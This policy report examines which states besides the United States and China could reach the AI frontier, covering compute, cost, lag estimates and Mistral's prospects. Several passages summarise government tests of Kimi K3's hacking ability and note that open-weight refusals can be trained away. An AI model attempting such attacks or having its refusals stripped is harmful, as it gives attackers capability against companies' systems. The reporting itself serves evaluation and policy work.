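# Which states beyond the United States and China could reach the AI frontier

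## What the AI frontier is and who stands at it

General-purpose AI models are programs such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Companies train them on very large amounts of text and other data, and the models can then write, program, do mathematics and operate a computer. The AI frontier is the level of the most capable of these models at a given date, so it changes over time, and a model that was at the frontier in early 2025 is ordinary now. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or close to that level. Few organisations meet this definition in December 2026. The leaders are based in the United States, and their closest competitors, some months behind, are Chinese.

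Whether any other state could join the United States and China at the frontier matters a great deal for restraint agreements, in which states agree to pause, slow or cap the development of more capable AI. If the two countries made such an agreement and a third state could reach the frontier while they held back, that state would gain the lead they had given up. Expecting this would give either country a reason not to sign, or to cheat.

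Researchers measure how close a developer is to the frontier by the computation used to train its models, by the models' combined scores on several tests, or by how many months the developer trails the leader.

### Training compute and the 10^26 line

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can work it out in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run. The Nvidia H100, the AI chip analysts commonly use as a yardstick, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly four months to do 10^26 operations, and real runs take longer because chips rarely reach their peak.

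As a guide to capability the number is poor. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute where it can and also scores models on an index of its own, on which higher is better:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (operations) | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
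| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six months later with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Better methods explain some of the difference, and some may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The compute estimates are also uncertain because companies seldom publish the figures. Epoch AI marks its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative and has none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

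*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) takes its frontier threshold from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Schwab and colleagues treat a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026 and according to published third-party estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a model at or above that threshold. By this measure, none of the twenty jurisdictions, which include the European Union, hosts a frontier developer. The boundary cases are France and Canada, because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but both companies fall below the threshold.

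The test is clear but rough. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10^25) are far below 10^26, yet Schwab and colleagues count China as one of the two countries that produce frontier models. GPT-5 would miss the threshold too. The threshold is also fixed, while training runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that xAI crossed it with Grok 3 in February 2025, so a French or Korean company could cross it next year and still be far behind.

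### Capability indexes

Testing the models is more direct. A single test, or benchmark, stops separating the best models once they get nearly everything right. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that links a model's general score to its expected result. The index can then rank models released years apart. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a rival index built on the same idea.

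The press often turns such scores into percentages, which is a mistake. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a trade-press report, relays a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the Chinese shortfall averaged 10 to 15 percent over a year, then shrank to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. Small percentages can correspond to large differences in capability. On Epoch AI's scale, which sets GPT-5 at 150 and has an arbitrary zero, the GPT-4 of March 2023 is only 20 percent behind GPT-5.5, a model three years newer that can do much more. A 5 percent gap on that scale is about eight points, the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

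A model can also come close to the leaders on average and still be far behind in the one skill a government cares about. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best American models on general rankings. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises British and American government tests of its hacking ability. On 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American leaders. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

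The leading companies hold stronger models than they release, and outsiders cannot test them. Epoch AI's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system without a score, and Anthropic has kept Mythos, its most advanced model, for selected organisations while selling the public a more limited version called Fable. Followers may also hold models back, but the gap between them and the best existing model is probably larger than any public ranking suggests, and nobody outside the companies can measure it.

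### Lag in months

A model's lag is the number of months since the frontier was at that model's level. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an Epoch score of 152. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153, on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind the frontier.

Measured this way, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap stayed between four and fourteen months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed one of them, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of which no developer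 could have trained on. Including those two may explain part of the disagreement, since companies can tune a model to public tests.

A six-month lag also represents nearly twice as large a capability gap today as it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024.

The lag is measured while every developer is pushing ahead, so it tells anyone considering restraint little about what would happen if the leader slowed down. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what is homegrown (domestic chips, talent and data) and what comes from the United States, including through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If the leader stopped producing things to copy, a follower that relied mostly on the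 second kind would lose much of its momentum, while one with its own chips and researchers would keep advancing. The argument is about China, but it applies to any state that trails.

### The standing in December 2026

The three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record of 174 on the Epoch index, up from the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index. Google makes the Gemini 4 family. Meta and xAI also train large models in the United States.

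China has more contenders than the United States and no settled leader. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese developers against three leading American ones. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier.

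Estimates of how far China trails the United States vary. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the gap at a couple of weeks. Both estimates came before the autumn's American releases. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported a possible gap of up to nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. A fair reading of these estimates is a gap of four to nine months between released models. That is not a comfortable margin, since Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about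 $1,000 each.

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country. Since 2023 every model at the top of the Epoch index has been American, and Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute of the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios, "Right now, it's a U.S. versus China question" (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

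Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The often-repeated figure of 90 percent for the United States and China combined comes from an older Epoch AI count of computing clusters as of May 2025, which gave the United States three-quarters and China 15 percent. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's summary of Epoch data, puts the European Union's share below 5 percent.

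The Chinese share is the least certain of these numbers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of all Chinese compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even so, the difference in scale is clear. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

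### Hosting, owning and directing

National shares of compute can mislead, because a country that hosts many AI chips is not necessarily on its way to having frontier AI. "Having AI" can mean four different things.

Hosting data centres gives a state tax revenue and some physical control over the machines, but it does not determine whose models run on them. Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling that a Chinese company can generally rent chips outside China under current American rules. In Abu Dhabi, the American company Oracle operates the government's "sovereign" AI cloud on Nvidia hardware.

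AI chips often belong to neither the state that hosts them nor the developer that uses them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so Epoch AI keeps a separate count of chips by user.

A country may instead be home to the developer, or to the firm that owns it. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) shows that where companies have their headquarters can differ widely from where they operate. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while operations located there account for one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while operations located there account for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor local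 operations establish government control. Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because it is a London laboratory with an American owner. Epoch AI's tables have listed its Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States at one time, and under the United States alone at another.

Control is the power to make a developer start or stop work on a model, or withhold it. A restraint agreement depends on this power because a government can promise restraint only for companies it controls.

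### The June 2026 cut-off

The United States showed in June 2026 that it had such power. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

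An export control directive from the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. The government reportedly acted because the models were good at finding security flaws. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Anthropic's models came back in July, and the government later dropped the limits on OpenAI as well.

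The interruption lasted weeks, but it confirmed an old worry about dependence. How concerned a government should be depends on what Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a country that loses access can use a Chinese open-weight model instead. If it grows, a country without a developer has a strong reason to want one.

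*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks 185 government-backed projects to gain national control over AI chips, models or data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Few of the tracked projects aim at the frontier. Most of the model projects adapt another developer's open-weight model to a local language, and only 21 train a model from scratch.

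To reach the frontier, a state needs chips and the electricity to run them, enough money to keep buying as each generation of models costs more than the last, and researchers who know how to train models at this scale. The United States and China hold a large share of all three. Money buys chips only while someone is willing to sell them, and CNAS finds it hard to envision any national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

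## What it costs to reach the frontier and what a latecomer can copy

A state must spend several times more each year to stay at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in the compute used to train frontier language models at about five times a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year. Frontier developers have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the chips and training for longer, but neither can go on indefinitely. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs probably stop making economic sense.

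Cost rises more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per dollar. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in leading-edge costs at two to three and a half times a year. Anthropic's budget has grown faster, from $433 million for compute and infrastructure in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

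### Chips, buildings and electricity

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that by December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or about two kilowatts a chip. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and at an assumed $40,000 the chips in such a cluster would cost $4 billion. Bank of America estimates that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost of a current AI data centre, which would bring the whole site to at least $5 billion.

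A one-gigawatt data centre uses the entire output of a typical nuclear power plant and could run about half a million of these chips. On the same assumptions, the chips alone would cost at least $25 billion, and servers and networking would add to that. Owners replace chips every three to six years, so they would have to spend most of this money again within a decade.

America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP, according to a June figure from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the companies have since raised their plans. No government outside the United States and China could match that, but a challenger would not need to, because those companies also build compute for customers who rent it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that a lot of the world's AI compute goes to users other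 than the top developers. Anthropic's bill of almost $40 billion a year is a better guide to what a single frontier developer needs, and it may be several times larger by the end of 2027.

### Speed to power

Policymakers who want data centres tend to offer cheap electricity and tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested that instinct with a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries, which counts construction, equipment, electricity, taxes, delays and twelve years of revenue. In the United States such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The model gives these losses from changes in its circumstances:

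| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay costs so much because a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Electricity, by contrast, costs less than a tenth of revenue.

The time from final approval to the first running chips depends heavily on the country. The paper estimates 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning and the year or so a site needs to reach full capacity. The main obstacle is usually connecting to the electricity grid. In North America, the large transformers needed to carry the extra power take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five.

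The ranking by value closely follows the waiting times. The Emirates come first, followed by the United States, Finland, Canada and India. Germany is last, with France, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Australia between it and India. Small changes reorder the list. An extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, while building a year faster would lift India to second. The baseline excludes the war with Iran. In the paper's scenario of a long war, higher insurance and construction costs and a year's delay push the Emirates down to sixth.

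The model ranks places by how profitable a data centre would be there, not by how well they suit building a frontier model. According to the paper, a 100-megawatt site is no longer large enough for frontier training, and the calculation assumes that every country can buy the same chips at about the same price. Getting power quickly is of little use to a buyer if the United States refuses an export licence for the chips. Still, delay probably hurts a latecomer more than the dollar figures suggest. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about elevenfold in the eighteen months that separate a German project from an American one, and a German cluster designed to match the frontier would be badly out of date when it opened.

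### What the final run leaves out

Headlines about the cost of a model usually refer to the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of that run with all other spending on R&D compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's estimates for 2024, and the others come from documents MiniMax and Z.ai published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

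| Company | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that were never released. A government that budgeted only for the final run would need four to ten times its budget, not including staff pay. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of many runs from estimates of how much compute each used.

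Staff are expensive too. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The teams need not be large. Moonshot had roughly 300 employees when it released Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. But a newcomer lacks people who have already trained models at this scale, and almost all of them work in companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code, so a newcomer can acquire much of the know-how only by hiring someone who has it. Researchers move from OpenAI to companies such as France's Mistral, but also in the other direction, usually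 for more compute and better pay.

Serving users also takes computing power, so a company with a popular model must divide its chips between customers and research. When Kimi K3 came out, demand was so high that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers.

### Why following is cheaper

A follower's great advantage is that the compute needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. Estimates of its speed vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates about threefold progress a year from the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark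 Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which considers only the cheapest model to reach each level so far. That measure is the most relevant to a latecomer, but it probably reflects copying as well as better methods.

Followers learn about some of the progress from publications. Chinese developers in particular describe their methods in detail, and rivals build on them. Even when a company says little, competitors who know that something works have a better idea of where to look. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced similar models within months. DeepSeek's version took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, perhaps a tenth of what o1 had needed. Copying still takes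 time, since a developer has to work out the details and then run the training, which alone may take three months.

Open-weight models are the quickest shortcut. A state can download one and adapt it to its own language or needs at a small fraction of the original cost, as most national model projects do. The state then matches the strongest open model on the day of the download, but it depends on the original developer for the next improvement. Several national models, whether adapted this way or trained from scratch, could not keep up.

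The last shortcut is distillation. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes only about four billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and MiniMax may have drawn around 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI judges in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably by less than the tenfold gap that separates many Chinese companies from the leaders. It works worse as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 80 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 73 percent and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 29 percent. Followers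 also cannot distil models that the leaders keep to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

### How far behind a smaller budget leaves a follower

A simple formula turns a shortage of compute into a delay. Suppose the leader's training compute grows c-fold a year, and better algorithms make each operation a-fold more productive. The leader's effective compute then grows by c × a every year. A follower with the same algorithms, the same growth rates and 1/s of the compute stands where the leader stood when its effective compute was s times smaller. The lag in years is therefore:

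lag = ln(s) / ln(c × a)

With c = 3.3 and a = 3, a follower with one-fiftieth of the leader's compute lags by ln(50) / ln(9.9), or about 1.7 years. The 3.3 is the Stanford report's figure for yearly growth in the world's total AI computing capacity, which is a poor stand-in for growth at the frontier. With Epoch AI's figure for current growth in training compute (fivefold a year) and its best guess for algorithmic progress (tenfold), the lag is exactly one year. The table shows how the lag changes with the assumptions.

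| Compute growth (c) | Algorithmic progress (a) | Lag with 1/50 of the compute | Lag with 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 3 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 2 | 20 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 10 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 50 | 9 months | 5 months |
| 2.5 | 10 | 15 months | 9 months |

The middle row fits the record fairly well. It implies that Chinese developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute should trail by seven months, which was their average lag from 2023 to 2025. Some of that agreement must be luck, because a is so uncertain.

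Faster progress shortens the lag because the leader needs fewer months to increase its effective compute fiftyfold. The follower still has one-fiftieth of the leader's effective compute, so it is no closer in capability. The formula also assumes that the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's. A state that buys one large cluster and then stops will fall further behind every month.

The formula omits several things that work against a small follower. The "same algorithms" assumption favors the follower, since leaders keep their newest methods secret for a while. Some methods also bring larger gains at larger scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6 at 10^15 operations and by 26 at thirty times that size. Leaders can also put more copies of better models to work on their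 own research. Distillation, however, helps the follower. If it cuts the compute a follower needs fivefold, one-fiftieth of the compute is equivalent to one-tenth, and the lag in the middle row falls from twelve months to seven.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long an outsider would take to catch up if the leaders stopped under a restraint agreement and the outsider did not. If the outsider kept up its own growth, it would reach the point where the leaders stopped in about the time shown as the lag in the table. It would probably take longer, because there would be nothing new to copy.

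### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Days before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token.

How close Kimi K3 came to the frontier depends on the measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, which gives harder tests more weight. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, guessed six months and thought K3 did somewhat better on benchmarks than in use. The longer estimates are more convincing because K3 was still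 behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark.

The joint British and American test found that K3 trailed the best closed models by a larger margin in hacking, but was a clear advance on earlier open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on the test of browser flaws, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. In a simulated attack on a company, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies at most to small and poorly protected companies, and the institutes call their findings preliminary.

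Moonshot got there partly by using compute efficiently. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," its president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in the year, as quoted in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. In *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling traces several of the methods to DeepSeek's publications, including how the model compresses its working memory and divides work among its 896 specialised sub-networks. Distillation also helped, though nobody outside Moonshot knows how much. Axios reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had an incentive to emphasise distillation, does not think it can explain K3's performance.

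A latecomer could use much of Kimi K3 today, because Moonshot has released its weights, its code and some of its training tools. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that Moonshot kept the training data, so nobody can rebuild the model from scratch.

Most states would also struggle to build a company like Moonshot. It was founded in 2023 and had learned from training several large models before K3. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in it, and before K3 it was seeking about $2 billion more at a valuation of roughly $30 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 Raises Stakes in China's Open-Weight AI Race*. It could build on its domestic rivals' papers, and it had paying customers. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* estimates that its annualised revenue rose from $200 million in April to $1 billion in August. China also has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than the whole European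 Union.

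## France and the European Union

No company in the European Union has the backing Moonshot had, but France's Mistral AI comes closest. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta. Mistral trains general-purpose models from scratch, publishes the weights of most of them, and sells software and computing capacity to companies and governments.

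### Mistral Large 4

Mistral previewed its newest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, about half as many as Kimi K3 uses.

The training run took about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A Grace Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster amounted to some 9,500 H100-equivalents, which would perform roughly 5 × 10^25 operations in two months at peak speed. Real runs rarely get more than 40 percent of the peak, so the true figure is probably near 2 × 10^25, well short of the 10^26 line and about what GPT-4 took in 2023.

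Artificial Analysis at first gave the preview 38 points on its index. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that this score made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but put it behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Mistral's previous large model, Large 3, released ten months earlier, scored 9 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*. Large 3 did not reason at length before answering, which accounts for part of the increase.

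Three weeks after the preview, Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder version, and Large 4's score fell by a third. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from French trade press, explains that 60 percent of the new tests are private or have secret answers. Twelve open models lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The likeliest reason is that developers of open models had tuned them to public tests, but nobody outside Artificial Analysis can check the private ones. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the scores for the company's own models:

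| Model | Developer | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 |
| Mistral Large 4, as released | Mistral (France) | 26 |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | Mistral (France) | 25 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | 25 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral (France) | 5 |

Medium 3.5 was the company's flagship as late as September.

Large 4 does better at programming than its overall score suggests. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's work, Mistral reports 19.7 percent for Large 4, just ahead of DeepSeek's 19.3 and Kimi K3's 17.3. Anthropic reports 49.1 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to Kimi K3 in 64 percent of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 percent.

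Mistral's boldest claim is about cybersecurity. Large 4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refuse the task, so the ranking partly measures refusal policy, as Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests, but this offers little protection because anyone can download the weights and train the refusals away.

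These scores allow a rough estimate of Mistral's lag in months. Kimi K3 was four to five months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index when it came out in mid-July, so the frontier reached K3's level in about February. Large 4 ranked below K3 on general ability and came out at the end of October, which puts it at least eight months behind. If K3 was as close to the leaders as the older Artificial Analysis index implied, that minimum is nearer five months. Comparing chips gives a similar estimate. In December 2025, OpenAI's Abilene site had about 100,000 chips of the same family, 26 times as many as Mistral used. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve tenfold a year, the lag formula converts that gap to ten months. OpenAI has added chips since. A fair estimate is a lag of eight months to a year, which puts Mistral behind the best Chinese companies as well as the American ones.

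### Three billion euros

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion, about $3.5 billion, at a valuation above €21 billion. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, it was the largest sale of shares to investors ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round. Mistral's valuation nearly doubled, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026). Mensch wants the money to train "bigger and faster models", as quoted in Kobie's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* (2026).

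Mistral's record funding round would cover about a month of Anthropic's compute bill, which is now nearly $10 billion a quarter. That bill is growing about fourfold a year, so Mistral would have to raise some €12 billion in 2027 to cover a month of it then.

Mistral's revenue will not close the gap soon. In April, the company forecast revenue of $80 million a month by the end of the year (Deutscher 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). That is a little under $1 billion a year, or about what Anthropic spends on compute in nine days.

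In March 2026 Mistral also raised $830 million in debt to equip a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia chips, and it plans another site in Sweden. Lenders will finance chips more readily than research because customers pay to rent the chips and lenders can seize and resell them.

### A developer or a landlord

Mistral's cloud service rents out chips, which has raised the main doubt about the company, that it is turning into a seller of computing capacity with a model business attached. Its catalogue includes GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral:モデルの知能、性能、料金*. Shortly before the September round, it also announced a deal with HUMAIN, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. All three activities make commercial sense even if Mistral never trains a frontier model.

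Mistral answers that its businesses support each other. It calls its frontier research "the foundation underpinning its infrastructure, products and sovereignty", and selling capacity helps to pay for the research. Large 4 is decent evidence for this view, because a company that had given up on training would not have used its own cluster for two months to train a trillion-parameter model, then worked for three more weeks to improve it.

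Commercial incentives still steer Mistral away from the frontier. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pitches Large 4 to businesses that fear losing access to closed American models, a fear the June cut-off justified. These customers want a model that is good enough and that Washington cannot switch off, and they will not pay ten times as much for the last eight months of progress. Mistral more or less concedes this when it writes that the central question used to be who could build the most powerful model, whereas organisations now ask how to use AI without giving up control. *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (LeMagIT, 2026) names the cost of running Large 4 as its biggest flaw, and that expense competes with research for money.

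### Other European developers

AMI Labs is the best-funded of the newer companies. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded it in Paris after he left Meta, and it raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end. AMI Labs is building "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in a physical scene rather than which word comes next. If he is right, Europe could reach a different frontier without first matching the American one, but otherwise AMI Labs adds little to Europe's position beyond a good research team.

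The other European projects are less ambitious or focus on different kinds of models. Germany's Black Forest Labs makes image generators. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists two smaller French language-model projects, Claire and LUCIE. The multinational BLOOM project and Germany's Aleph Alpha were once more ambitious but fell behind.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

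European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, with a target of €200 billion of investment in European AI. Private companies and investors had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission promised to mobilise the other €50 billion. Pledges of this kind commit nobody to a date or a project, so the €200 billion is better read as an ambition than a budget.

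The concrete part of the EU's plan is a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", four or five data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would draw about a fifth of a gigawatt and cost at least $5 billion, matching OpenAI's Abilene site as it stood in December 2025. Five of them together would equal one of the gigawatt data centres that American companies are already building.

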